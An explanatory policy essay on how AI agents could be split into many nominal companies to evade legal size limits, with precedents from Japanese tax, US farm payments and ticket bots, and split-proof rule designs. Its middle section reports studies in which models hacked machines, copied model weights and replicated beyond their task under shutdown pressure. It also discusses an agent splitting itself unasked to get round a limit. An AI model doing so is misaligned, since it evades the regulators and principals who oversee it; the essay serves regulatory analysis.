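# Splitting AI Agents to Evade Size Limits, and How Regulators Could Define Common Control

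## How splitting defeats a size limit

A size limit is a legal ceiling on what one actor may own, control or do, or a threshold above which extra duties begin. Banking, competition and securities law all contain such limits. Lawmakers could write similar ones for AI agents, meaning AI systems that choose and carry out actions toward a goal without a person approving each step. These might limit an agent's assets or the computing power it uses. Splitting can defeat either kind of limit by dividing one actor into several nominally separate ones that each stay under the limit but still act as one.

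A hypothetical law bars any AI agent from holding more than $10 million in assets. One agent runs a company that buys and leases out warehouses, and that company now holds $9 million. The agent's owner registers more companies, one at a time, for the same agent to run, and after two years ten companies hold $9 million each. An inspector who checks any one company's books finds it $1 million under the limit. Together the companies hold $90 million, nine times the limit, and one agent decides what each of them buys.

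To counter splitting, the inspector adds the ten companies' holdings together and applies the limit to the total, a step called aggregation. The addition is easy, but it makes no sense to combine the property of unrelated owners. The inspector therefore first needs a legal finding of common control, meaning that the ten companies answer to one decision-maker. Most of the difficulty of a rule against splitting is in making that finding.

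### Real and nominal division

Splitting evades a size limit only while the parts keep acting as one. Suppose the warehouse owner dies and leaves the ten companies, each with 9 million dollars, to ten different heirs. The heirs dislike one another, and each installs a different agent with different instructions. The total is still 90 million, but no single agent commands more than 10 million, which is all the law required. An actor that really breaks up under pressure from a limit has likewise complied with it.

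Ten independent companies and one actor split into ten companies may have identical paperwork, with ten registrations, ten bank accounts and ten sets of books, but they behave differently. An independent company would probably accept a deal that enriched it and ruined one of the other nine. A company that is part of a larger actor would refuse, because that actor would bear the loss as well as receive the gain. One refusal proves little, because old trading partners also turn down such deals, but the same refusal across hundreds of deals would be harder to explain away.

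Software can divide the day before a count and recombine the day after with almost no effort, so finding separate companies on the day of the count is weak evidence of who was making decisions a month earlier. Copies of an agent can also become independent gradually. Two copies may start out identical, receive different instructions from different owners, and after a year of separate work have little in common except their origin. A rule that permanently treated them as one actor would penalise the dispersal that the limit is meant to produce.

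### What a copy of an agent is

An agent has two layers. The bottom layer is a model, a trained program that takes in text and puts out more text or commands. The model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run it. The weights that agents copied in one 2026 experiment took up about 119 gigabytes, according to an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. A file of that size fits on a laptop. The top layer consists of instructions, a memory and some tools. An instance is one running copy of the model with its own instructions and memory, and a single set of weights can serve many instances at once.

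Copying an agent can mean copying either layer. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, keeps the upper layer in a few text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a research group that ran several of these agents, describes one file that holds the agent's personality, values and way of communicating, which the agent reads at the start of every session. A single command starts a new agent on a rented machine. *Personality self-replicators*, a March 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, argues that today's leading models would have great difficulty copying out their own weights and running elsewhere, whereas an OpenClaw-type agent only has to copy its text files. But such an agent depends more on outside resources, above all on whoever supplies the model.

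This means an inspector can't rely on shared weights to tell whether two companies run the same agent. Two of the ten warehouse companies could run identical text files on different vendors' models, while a dentist unrelated to the group rents the same model as one of them.

Splitting long predates software, so it is worth being clear about what copying changes. An owner who wanted ten companies to look independent used to need people to front them. Each of those people wanted money and had interests of their own, and any of them could quit, steal or talk to the police. A copied agent costs its computing time. It arrives with the full skill of the original and, if the owner copies the files too, the same memory and the same instructions, and it is gone when somebody deletes it. The expense and the risk of betrayal that used to restrain splitting shrink a good deal. (How alike copies stay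 in practice is a question for experiment.)

Copies also make the results harder to recognise. A shell entity, a company that exists on paper but makes no decisions of its own, has traditionally been recognisable by its lack of staff, correspondence and business activity. An AI instance placed inside the shell can answer its email and negotiate its rent. Computer scientists call the general pattern Sybil identities, meaning many identities that look independent but are run by one actor.

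### Who does the splitting

Whose idea it was to set up the ten companies matters a great deal for the law, although it doesn't affect the points made so far. Three cases need separate treatment.

In the simplest case, a person splits their own agents. The warehouse owner knows the limit, registers the companies and assigns an instance to each. Apart from the software, this is familiar misconduct. It resembles structuring, the offence of breaking up cash deposits to keep each one below a reporting threshold. The agent is a tool, and investigators can find evidence of intent in a person's messages and payments, as they usually do.

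In the next case, the agent does the splitting on instruction from its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. An order to "set up nine more companies so that we stay under the cap" leaves as clear a trail as the owner's own conduct would. Real instructions are often vaguer. If a principal writes "keep growing, and keep every company compliant", an able agent could end up with ten companies even though nobody mentioned splitting. Lawyers could then argue at length over whether the principal ordered the evasion or merely failed to rule it out.

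In the third case, an agent splits without being asked. Its principal wanted the warehouses run well and may not know that the other nine companies exist. Because no human intended to evade the limit, a prohibition that depends on a person's purpose would not cover this case, and a penalty on the principal would need another basis, such as poor supervision.

Existing legal terms don't fit the second and third cases well. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a "legal attribution gap", in which current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and that somebody gave it access, but cannot establish who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. The paper's deliberately broad definition of an AI agent includes an agent that another agent created, even as a copy of itself, and a system of several agents acting together.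 That breadth is sensible for assigning responsibility, but it makes a size limit ambiguous. Under this definition, the software in the ten warehouse companies counts as both ten agents and one agent, so a limit per agent has to specify which it measures.

### Software that runs a company

Software cannot own a warehouse, so something with legal standing, such as a company, has to hold the title and sign the lease. Ordinarily, a human owns the company and lets an agent run it, which requires no new law. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that existing American statutes even allow software to run a company with no human behind it.

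Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes the technique in four steps. The technique uses the limited liability company (LLC), a business form governed largely by a private contract called the operating agreement.

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member (the LLC's equivalent of a shareholder).
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as a particular piece of software determines.
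3. The founder transfers to the company whatever equipment and intellectual property the software needs.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company without any members.

The company that remains can own property, make contracts and sue, and its governing contract gives legal effect to the software's decisions. Bayern notes that outside regulation still applies to the company and that a state can bring an action to dissolve it.

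The main objection came from Matthew Scherer, who argued in a series of essays and then in a law review article that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member had left. Bayern characterises this as a claim that the idea is too crazy for courts to tolerate. He replies that the one-member company also looked like a loophole a few generations ago and is now uncontroversial. He adds that success in one state would be enough, because other states generally leave a company's internal governance to the law of the state that chartered it. Even if a company must have members, a founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Corporation statutes stop shares held in this circular way from voting, but the typical LLC statute has no such rule. Bayern also considers a worry drawn from work by Lauren Scholz, that a contract deferring to software in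 an open-ended way may be too indefinite to enforce. He replies that courts routinely enforce vaguer contracts.

The fallback, in which two LLCs own each other, matters to anyone drafting a rule against splitting, however the debate about memberless companies is resolved. Tracing ownership upwards to a person, the natural way to look for common control, fails here because the trace circles between the two companies.

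Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepted Bayern's reading of the statutes and found it alarming. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argues that software can lawfully have exclusive control of most kinds of legal entity in most countries, not just American LLCs. An entity can quickly and easily move to another jurisdiction to escape a regulator, and competition between states to sell charters makes it close to impossible for any one government to restrict such entities. Software that controls one entity can also form others and put other software in charge of them. LoPucki takes this point from Bayern, who compared legal personhood to fire that anyone who has it can pass on. Governments, particularly in the United States, cannot determine who controls the entities they charter. Most American states, LoPucki wrote, sell companies whose owners are entirely anonymous.

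Bayern and LoPucki disagree about how much to fear from AI-controlled companies. Bayern leaves the dangers for another occasion and notes that legislatures could repeal the statutes. Even if Scherer is right and courts dissolve every memberless company, an owner can still split an operation by putting a human name on each of ten LLCs and having one agent run them all. LoPucki's point about detection holds either way, because a state that does not record who controls its companies has no means of noticing that one agent runs ten of them. Bayern makes a similar concession, remarking that organisers who simply defied the law would be extremely hard to detect.

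### How far agents can copy themselves

When an owner splits an agent, the agent needs no special ability, because starting another instance is routine. The agent's own ability to make copies matters in the other two cases, most of all when it splits unasked, because the principal does not help.

*RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is now useful mainly as a baseline. It divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access to the new machines. The best of the seven models tested passed 15 of 20 families of tasks, where a pass meant a better than even chance of at least one success in ten tries. Every model failed to fool a bank-style identity check with a fabricated document. That failure matters for splitting because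 each new company needs its own bank account, but the check was never much of an obstacle for an agent with a cooperative human, and UK AISI expected the models to improve at it soon.

By December of that year, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the success rate on its simplified self-replication tests at 60 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. In February, the more cautious *International AI Safety Report 2026* covered a wider set of abilities that an AI system would need to escape human control, and found that systems did not consistently show them in deployment. Models that tried such things usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

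Results from later in 2026 are much stronger. In the Palisade Research study *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and leave a working copy of a model there. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI performed as follows.

| Model | Released | Attempts not refused | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
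| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 of 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 of 43 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 of 40 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 of 50 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 of 127 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 of 82 | 12 (33%) |

The percentages leave out refusals, which were frequent for some models. GPT-5.4 declined more than half the time. None of these six models copied itself. Their developers do not release their weights, so the models installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose weights anyone can download. Models with public weights did copy themselves. The small Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 percent of the attempts it did not refuse. In one run, it spread through a chain of four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt.

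Outside experts told Live Science they were unimpressed by the more dramatic readings. The models had orders to replicate and easy targets, and moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract notice. The second objection weakens as capable models get smaller. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on cheap household electronics such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. Models of up to 30 billion parameters (a parameter is one of the numbers in the weights) could already do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models managed the whole sequence in simplified tests, from which Anthropic had removed some security steps (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data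 Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026, a Reuters story). At their historical rate of improvement, small models would match that by the end of 2026. Such a replicator might spread slowly, doubling over days, but nobody could switch it off from a central point.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), a review from the same month, seems to contradict these findings. It rates the evidence for autonomous replication as only "speculative" because the two studies it assessed pointed in opposite directions. But it covers systems only up to mid-2025, before any of the models that did well in the Palisade tests existed, so the newer results supersede it on whether models can copy themselves at all. Its other criticism, that no experiment comes close enough to real conditions, still applies to the Palisade and Anthropic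 work, where the targets had few or no defences.

All of these tests measure whether a model can replicate when told to. There is less evidence on whether it would do so unasked. At the end of 2025, UK AISI had seen no sign of models trying to replicate spontaneously. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) instead gave more than 20 agents ordinary operational jobs, such as spreading a workload across servers or keeping a service running under threat of termination, and measured how often they made more copies than the job needed and how many extra they made. Uncontrolled replication was common under pressure. Air and colleagues, summarising that work, report that over half of the models attempted it.

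The two findings are compatible. An agent seems not to copy itself when it has no reason to, but it may well do so unprompted when more copies would help with its task. A commercial agent with a growth target and a legal size limit in its way would have such a reason. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tests agents in similar settings and identifies as a particular danger those that disregard a resource quota or an explicit instruction not to proliferate. A server quota is the closest thing in this research to a size limit, but it still differs from a statute, in which an agent's principal may also have a financial stake.

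## Estimating how much splitting a limit will cause

An owner has a reason to split an agent only when the extra size earns more than the extra parts cost to form, run and coordinate. A regulator can roughly estimate both amounts before writing any rule against splitting. If the estimated earnings far exceed the costs, the limit will need a strong anti-splitting rule from its first day.

### The calculation for one owner

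Suppose the warehouse owner has $100 million to invest, the limit is still $10 million per agent, and warehouses return 5 percent a year. If the owner obeys the limit, they invest $10 million and earn $500,000 a year. Splitting the money among ten companies raises that to $5 million, a gain of $4.5 million. If registration, bookkeeping and an address cost $5,000 a year per company, the nine extra companies cost $45,000 a year, or 1 percent of the gain.

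The cost of coordination is harder to estimate. Someone has to stop two of the companies from bidding against each other for the same building, move cash to whichever company needs it, and keep all ten following the same plan. The table shows how much the owner gains from splitting at different coordination costs, after paying the $45,000.

| Coordination cost per extra company, per year | Net gain from splitting, per year |
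|---|---|
| $0 | $4,455,000 |
| $50,000 | $4,005,000 |
| $250,000 | $2,205,000 |
| $495,000 | $0 |
| $600,000 | loss of $945,000 |

Splitting stops being profitable only when coordinating an extra company costs almost as much as that company earns. The table uses the same coordination cost for every company, which may understate the cost for large groups. If the owner has to coordinate every pair of companies, the second company adds one pair and the tenth adds nine. At $100,000 per pair, the owner gains by adding a fifth company but not a sixth, and so stops at $50 million. Such costs would limit splitting but not prevent it. Software has coordination costs too, since copies of an agent can interfere with one another.

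Two adjustments make the estimate more realistic. First, the owner could invest the $90 million elsewhere. If government bonds pay 4 percent, splitting earns only the extra 1 percent, or $900,000 a year, which is still twenty times the cost of the nine companies. Second, the owner might be fined. A one in ten chance each year of a $5 million fine costs $500,000 a year on average. After subtracting that and the cost of the companies, the owner would still earn $355,000 a year more than from bonds, if coordination were free.

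An extra company is worth adding when *rL* > *f* + *c* + *p*, where *L* is the limit, *r* is the yearly return above the next best use of the money, *f* is the yearly cost of forming and running the company, *c* is the cost of coordinating it, and *p* is the expected penalty it adds. A higher limit affects fewer owners, but it gives each of them a stronger reason to split because each extra company can hold more.

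### What a human front costs

Nominees are people who front companies for a hidden owner. The risk that they will steal, quit or testify is probably a bigger burden on the owner than their wages.

Suppose a nominee owns a $10 million warehouse company on paper. If the nominee sells the warehouses and disappears, the real owner can hardly sue without explaining the arrangement to a judge. If the owner puts the chance of this at 2 percent a year, the expected loss is $200,000 a year per company, forty times the assumed $5,000 fee. If the nominee merely quits, the owner has to find a replacement, and the former nominee still knows about the arrangement.

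The more nominees a group has, the more likely it is that one will testify. If each of nine nominees has a 5 percent chance of going to the authorities in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 37 percent in one year and 75 percent over three. The 5 percent rate is invented, but at any plausible rate a group of fifty nominees would be very fragile.

Replacing the nominees with copies of an agent removes the wages and the resignations, but whether it removes the theft depends on what the agent wants. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) works through the conditions under which an agent could trust a copy with property. An agent that wants the warehouses to do well can hand a company to an exact copy, because the copy wants the same thing. But if the agent wants to be the one who runs them well, each copy would try to take the assets for itself. Copies are also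 harder to trust when their instructions differ. In the paper's example, one instance is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to Copenhagen, and it is hard to say whether the two would cooperate or fight over the money. Ten warehouse companies would need at least slightly different instructions, although an owner who writes all ten sets can keep them compatible.

Arbel and colleagues also identify a cost that copying doesn't remove, since an agent can no longer spend the money it gives to its copy. That should restrain an agent with little money, but it doesn't restrain the warehouse owner, who has $90 million that the limit keeps out of the first company.

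A copy of an AI agent has no prison sentence to bargain down, so it has less reason than a person to testify. But it may leave logs, and an investigator who seizes one instance could read its instructions and perhaps learn about the other nine. Some human nominees will remain as long as banks and registries insist on a human name. But a person who only lends a name, while an agent holds the passwords, knows little and finds it harder to steal.

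### Japanese companies below a sales threshold

The best measurement of splitting comes from Japan, which introduced a 3 percent value-added tax (VAT) in April 1989. Under a VAT, a company normally owes tax on its sales minus the tax it has already paid on its purchases. Companies with yearly sales below 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) could use a shortcut. In most industries, the government assumed that their purchases made up 80 percent of sales, so they owed 0.6 percent of sales. A company whose purchases were only 65 percent of sales would otherwise have owed 1.05 percent, so the shortcut saved a company just under the threshold about $15,000 a year. A company with sales of a billion yen could get this saving only by splitting in two.

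Onji (2006), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, looked for such divisions in a survey of Japanese listed companies and their subsidiaries. Onji compared the sizes of almost 14,000 companies in 1988 with those of almost 16,000 in 1990, after reweighting the later sample to match the earlier one in industry, age, workforce and other traits. The share of companies with sales of 400 to 500 million yen rose by about 9 percent, and the share with sales of 500 million to a billion yen fell by about 5 percent. The same comparison for 1998 and 2000, when the 500 million yen threshold no longer existed, showed no such shift.

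Companies could have produced that pattern by holding back their sales instead of splitting, so Onji also examined 7,619 subsidiaries founded between 1985 and 1998. There was a burst of unusually small new subsidiaries while the tax advantage was strong, as we would expect if companies were splitting. Onji estimates that 10.7 to 12.7 percent of the group companies founded between July 1988 and March 1991 were created because of the tax. The response peaked 8 to 16 months after the tax began. A gain of $10,000 to $25,000 a year per company was enough to make smaller groups split, but large groups showed no significant response.

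In November 1988, one trucking group, S-Line, founded a subsidiary with the same representative, address and telephone number as a company it already owned. The two companies had combined sales of 529 million yen, just over the threshold.

One weakness in the result is that industries that stood to gain more from the tax did not consistently split more, which Onji attributes to poor data on what individual companies bought. The overall timing is still hard to explain without splitting. The estimate also describes splitting that met little legal resistance and did not need to be hidden, since a group could usually escape the anti-splitting provisions by funding the new company in a different way.

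For AI agents, the most useful finding is probably that companies often split off their transport divisions, which already ran fairly independently of the rest of the business. Groups divided where coordination was easiest. If copying agents makes coordination easy everywhere, a business could divide along many more lines than these did. Onji's figures can't be used to estimate how many, because human managers still had to run every new company.

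The study's "before" data come from a year in which companies already expected the tax and may have begun to react. A regulator who wants to measure splitting later should therefore count companies before announcing the limit.

### Farm subsidies in the United States

In the 1980s, US law capped direct crop payments at $50,000 a year per person and counted a corporation as a person. A farmer whose crops qualified for $100,000 could collect all of it by taking on a partner. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to find out how often this happened.

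The Agriculture Department kept no central record, so GAO's *Farm Payments* (1987) relied on a random sample of 1,800 people and entities that first received payments in 1984, 1985 or 1986. GAO sent questionnaires to the county offices that paid them. It counted a new recipient as a result of the payment limit if the farm had reorganised and someone else in the operation had received at least $40,000 the year before.

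On that definition, reorganisations added about 9,000 recipients in three years. GAO found that the number added each year rose from about 1,400 in 1984 to almost 5,700 in 1986, and that the new recipients collected about $328 million in all. Over the same period, total payments subject to the limit rose from $4.2 billion to about $8.8 billion, so more farmers reached the limit. This fits the calculation well, since the gain from splitting rose while the cost of adding a partner or corporation presumably changed little.

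GAO said it had not tried to prove intent. Farmers also reorganise for tax and inheritance reasons, and the study had no comparison group of farms that the limit didn't affect, so 9,000 probably overstates the splitting somewhat. The department had to approve every new recipient, but this was not a major obstacle. Reviews by GAO and the department's own inspector general found that officials had improperly approved more than 20 percent of the cases checked.

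The study also estimated splitting across a whole population. GAO projected how many farmers would reach the limit in each coming year, then applied the rate at which such farmers had been reorganising. It forecast 31,300 additional recipients by 1989 and $2.3 billion in added costs. A regulator could do the same for AI agents by estimating how many owners a limit will constrain and what share of them will split, although at first it would have to guess the share.

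Congress changed the law in 1987, so the forecast could not be tested cleanly. The Agriculture Department had proposed counting a company's payments against the limits of its owners. GAO supported this but warned that farmers could still get around the limits in at least one way, by dividing their land and leasing it to outside investors who each qualified for payments. GAO's *Agriculture Payments* (1991) later concluded that the effectiveness of efforts to reduce payments "has been limited". An estimate made before a reform should therefore allow for the splitting that the reform will not prevent.

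Farm partners were often real people with a claim on the money, and some wanted a share. A copied agent would not demand one, so on this point the farm figures may understate what agents would do. One department made every farm payment and could refuse to pay, whereas a limit on assets involves no payment that a single body could refuse.

### Ticket limits and thousands of accounts

Concert tickets are a closer match to software because an extra buyer account costs almost nothing. Sellers cap tickets per customer, and the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 forbids getting around the technical measures that enforce the cap. In August 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Key Investment Group, a ticket broker in Maryland. The FTC alleges that the group bought at least 379,776 tickets in just over a year for nearly $57 million and resold some for about $64 million.

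The opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland in *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026) describes the alleged method, although it gives a lower ticket total of 107,265 for about the same period. The group had more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts. Many were in the names of made-up people, and the group borrowed others from friends and family and bought hundreds from strangers. It also used thousands of credit card numbers, and hundreds of SIM cards to receive verification codes. For one Taylor Swift concert with a six-ticket limit, 49 accounts bought 273 tickets. That is an average of between five and six each, so the group could have bought them all by splitting alone, with no account over the limit. For a Bruce Springsteen show with a four-ticket limit, 277 accounts bought 1,530 tickets, also an average of more than five each, so some accounts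 must have broken the limit.

The group made $20,900.84 from the Springsteen tickets, according to the opinion. That is less than $14 a ticket, so it is presumably the markup and not the full resale price. It is also only about $75 per account, which shows that a very small gain per part can justify using hundreds of parts when each is cheap enough.

No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In April 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case and rejected the group's argument that the Act covers only automated buying. In June the same court dismissed the group's own suit against the FTC (Koenig, 2026, *BOTS Act Judge Reverses, Tosses Challenge To FTC Case*). Part of the defence is the group's complaint, quoted in Relix's *FTC Targets Secondary Ticketing Industry for BOTS Act Violations*, that the FTC applies ticket limits "on a company level and not individual".

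The group also argues that Ticketmaster knew about the accounts and tolerated them. An owner who expects no enforcement can leave the penalty out of the calculation. In its complaint, as PYMNTS describes it, the FTC says that Ticketmaster had flagged the group and other brokers by 2018, and had warned internally of "serious negative economic impact" if it enforced its limits more tightly. The FTC is also suing Ticketmaster, alleging that it knowingly ignored fake accounts while collecting fees on both the original sale and the resale. *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules* (Houghton, 2026) reports that a judge let that case proceed in September. Ticketmaster says that it enforces its limits and that the suit will fail. Companies that rent out AI models could have a similar conflict of interest if lawmakers left them to enforce a limit on agents, since every extra instance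 is another sale.

Penalties have been modest so far. A Georgia broker, Elite Events and Tickets, agreed to pay $300,000 over allegations that it had used illegal means to buy and resell tickets worth millions (Sicurella, *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica*, 2026). An executive of Key Investment Group had already signed a settlement with Washington State in 2018 over software that evaded Ticketmaster's controls. The scale is growing, or at least the authorities are finding larger cases. In October 2026 the Justice Department sued a San Diego broker, REPS & Co, for allegedly using thousands of accounts to buy 18.5 million tickets to more than 83,000 events (ROMBO Magazine, *Justice Department Sues San Diego Ticket Broker Over 18.5 Million Tickets*, 2026).

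Lawsuits target the most extreme offenders, so these cases can't be used to estimate what share of buyers split. An account also only has to work for a few minutes, whereas a warehouse company has to operate for years, answer its tenants and file its taxes. Until recently, that difference would have kept the number of companies far below the number of accounts, but an agent that can run a company itself narrows the gap.

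| Limit | Gain from one extra part | Splitting found or alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese VAT threshold | $10,000 to $25,000 a year | 10.7 to 12.7% of new group companies |
| US farm payments | up to $50,000 a year | about 9,000 new recipients in three years |
| Tickets per customer | about $75 for one show | more than 13,000 accounts in one group |

### Whether fees and minimum capital would stop it

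Arbel and colleagues expect much less proliferation. They propose a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which identifiable humans would own and AI agents would run. In a footnote, they respond to the worry that agents will set up a new A-corp for every instance. They argue that the registration and capitalisation costs of each one "create friction", and that so many entities would hamper a business's operations. They point out that AT&T has not spun off millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. They give no figure for either cost.

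Their reply is reasonable when there are no size limits. An extra company then earns nothing by being separate, so even a small fee discourages creating one. AT&T, for example, had nothing to gain from a million subsidiaries. Businesses do split when they gain from it, as taxi owners did when they put their cabs into many small companies. Under a size limit, each extra company is worth the return on everything it can hold, so the fee has to match that return to deter splitting. The table gives the yearly fee per company that would make splitting pointless if coordination were free and nobody expected a penalty.

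| Limit per agent | Fee needed at a 5% return | Fee needed at a 1% return |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| $1 million | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| $10 million | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| $100 million | $5 million | $1 million |

At a 5 percent return, the assumed fee of $5,000 a year would stop splitting only if the limit were $100,000 or less. A one-time fee would have to be several times larger, because the company keeps earning every year. Japan's registration tax, for example, was a one-time charge that started at 150,000 yen, or about $1,000. A new company that saved $10,000 a year in VAT recovered it in about five weeks.

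Minimum capital is even weaker against an owner like the one with the warehouses. It is a deposit rather than a charge, and someone who plans to put $10 million into each company already meets any lower minimum. Even if a rule froze half of that money in a blocked account, the other $5 million would earn $250,000 a year. The frozen sum would have to be nearly as large as the limit to remove the gain entirely.

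The footnote is much more convincing when the splitter needs many nearly empty parts, as with a limit on purchases, trades or accounts. In 1990 Japan passed a law that required joint-stock companies to have at least 10 million yen in capital, or about $67,000. If that minimum had applied to each of Key Investment Group's 13,000 accounts, the group would have needed about $870 million. But friction has to cover every legal form to deter splitting. Onji notes that a wave of small joint-stock companies converted to limited liability companies in 1996 because of the new minimum. Onji also finds that the rule does not explain the decline in tax-motivated splitting, which began before the rule applied.

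A flat fee of $500,000 a year would stop the warehouse owner from splitting, but almost no small business could then afford an agent-run company. Charging little for an owner's first company and much more for the tenth would fix this only if the registry knew that all ten had the same owner. If it knew that, it could apply the limit to their total and would not need the fee.

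## Choosing what the limit counts

Every size limit specifies a quantity and a holder. If no AI agent may own more than $10 million, the quantity is dollars of assets and the holder is the agent. Splitting increases the number of holders without changing the total quantity. The warehouse owner with ten companies still has $90 million, but it is now divided among those companies. Someone drafting a limit can respond by choosing a burden whose total stays the same however many holders share it, or a kind of holder that is hard to duplicate.

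### When a burden rewards splitting

Write *T*(*x*) for the yearly cost that a rule imposes on an agent of size *x*. It can include taxes, fees, paperwork and the profit an owner gives up because of a ban. An owner never saves money by dividing an agent of size *x* + *y* into two parts if, for all sizes *x* and *y*,

*T*(*x* + *y*) ≤ *T*(*x*) + *T*(*y*).

In words, the whole never bears more than its parts would bear separately. The table applies four invented rules to the warehouse business.

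| Yearly burden | One agent with $90 million | Ten agents with $9 million each |
|---|---|---|
| Duties costing $2 million for any agent above $10 million | $2 million | $0 |
| 1% of the first $10 million, 3% of the rest | $2.5 million | $900,000 |
| 1% of everything | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| $50,000 per agent, plus 1% of everything | $950,000 | $1.4 million |

The threshold in the first row fails the condition completely, because ten small agents bear no burden. A rising rate doesn't solve the problem either. Under the rule in the second row, each extra company moves another $10 million into the 1 percent band and saves $200,000 a year, until nine companies hold $10 million each.

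A drafter can test a schedule without trying every combination of sizes by checking whether the burden per dollar, *T*(*x*)/*x*, ever rises with size. If it never does, splitting cannot reduce the total burden, because each part bears at least its proportional share of what the whole would bear.

Size limits are usually meant to burden large agents more heavily than small ones. Suppose a rule exempts agents holding up to $10 million. An owner can divide any larger holding into pieces of $10 million or less, each of which is exempt. Splitting would then bring no advantage only if the whole holding were exempt too. A rule that exempts small agents and burdens large ones therefore rewards splitting, unless splitting is expensive or the regulator adds the pieces together.

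The flat fee in the last row deters splitting only by taking a larger share of small agents' assets. An agent with $1 million would pay 6 percent of its assets, while the agent with $90 million would pay just over 1 percent. The fee also rewards merging, which a size limit should discourage.

A rule rewards neither splitting nor merging only if the burden on a combined agent equals the total burden on its parts, whatever their sizes. If the burden is never negative, only a proportional charge, *T*(*x*) = *tx*, meets this condition. But such a charge sets no ceiling on size. An agent with $90 billion could pay a 1 percent charge and keep growing.

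### Sharing out a fixed amount

Instead of charging for size, a regulator might ration a resource such as computing capacity. If agents asked for 1,000 units and only 400 were available, each would receive an award. The inequality for charges would then be reversed, and an agent would gain nothing by splitting if the whole received at least as much as its parts would receive in total. Economists have studied this as the bankruptcy problem, in which creditors divide an estate too small to pay all their claims.

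*Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (de Frutos, 1999) shows that an apparently fair rule for dividing a bankrupt estate, taken from the Talmud, can reward splitting. When the estate is less than half of all claims, everyone receives the same amount, except that nobody receives more than half of their claim. Creditors claiming 100, 200, 300 and 400 from an estate of 400 get 50, 100, 125 and 125. If the largest creditor poses as two creditors claiming 200 each, both receive 87.5, so that creditor's total rises from 125 to 175. With a larger estate, the same rule rewards merging. De Frutos notes that a bank could split its claim this way by transferring parts of it to subsidiaries.

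Proportional division gives the largest creditor a total of 160 whether it claims under one name or fifty. Barry O'Neill proved in 1982 that no other rule resists both splitting and merging, provided that the rule treats equal claims equally, doesn't jump at every point as claims change, and is unaffected by claimants who claim nothing. De Frutos later showed that the result holds without those conditions.

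The proof's main idea is to split the 1,000 units of claims into 1,000 claims of one unit each. Identical claims must receive identical awards, since otherwise a creditor could gain by splitting its claim and using a name that receives more. Each one-unit claim therefore gets a thousandth of the estate. Merging claims must not change anyone's total, so the creditor with 400 of them receives 400 thousandths. If a claim doesn't divide evenly, its award is bounded by the awards for smaller and larger claims that do.

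The result still assumes at least three potential claimants, a rule that always hands out the whole amount, and awards that are never negative (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005, *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*). The rule has to resist only splits and mergers that involve two claimants at a time. Copies of an agent with equal holdings are an even narrower case, but *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems* (Calleja and Llerena Garrés, 2022) proves that resisting splits and mergers among identical claimants is enough to force proportional division, at least when every claim is a positive rational number.

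Someone who worries only about splitting has more rules to choose from, but the additional ones tend to favor large claims. One of them takes the same amount off every claim, stopping at zero. In the example with an estate of 400, the largest creditor would get about 233 and the smallest nothing. A regulator trying to restrain large agents would probably not want that.

All of these results also assume that everybody knows the true claims. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) studies claimants who can exaggerate and must pay to prove their claims. Proportional division then can't guarantee honest claims if proving a true claim costs anything. A claimant who already accounts for nearly all the claims gains almost nothing by proving one more dollar, so even a small legal bill makes it worth claiming less. With two claimants, a different Talmudic rule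 keeps claims honest even when proof costs half the amount at stake, but that rule is the two-person form of the one that gave claimants a reason to split above. A regulator that shares out capacity in proportion to size should probably be the one to pay for measuring size.

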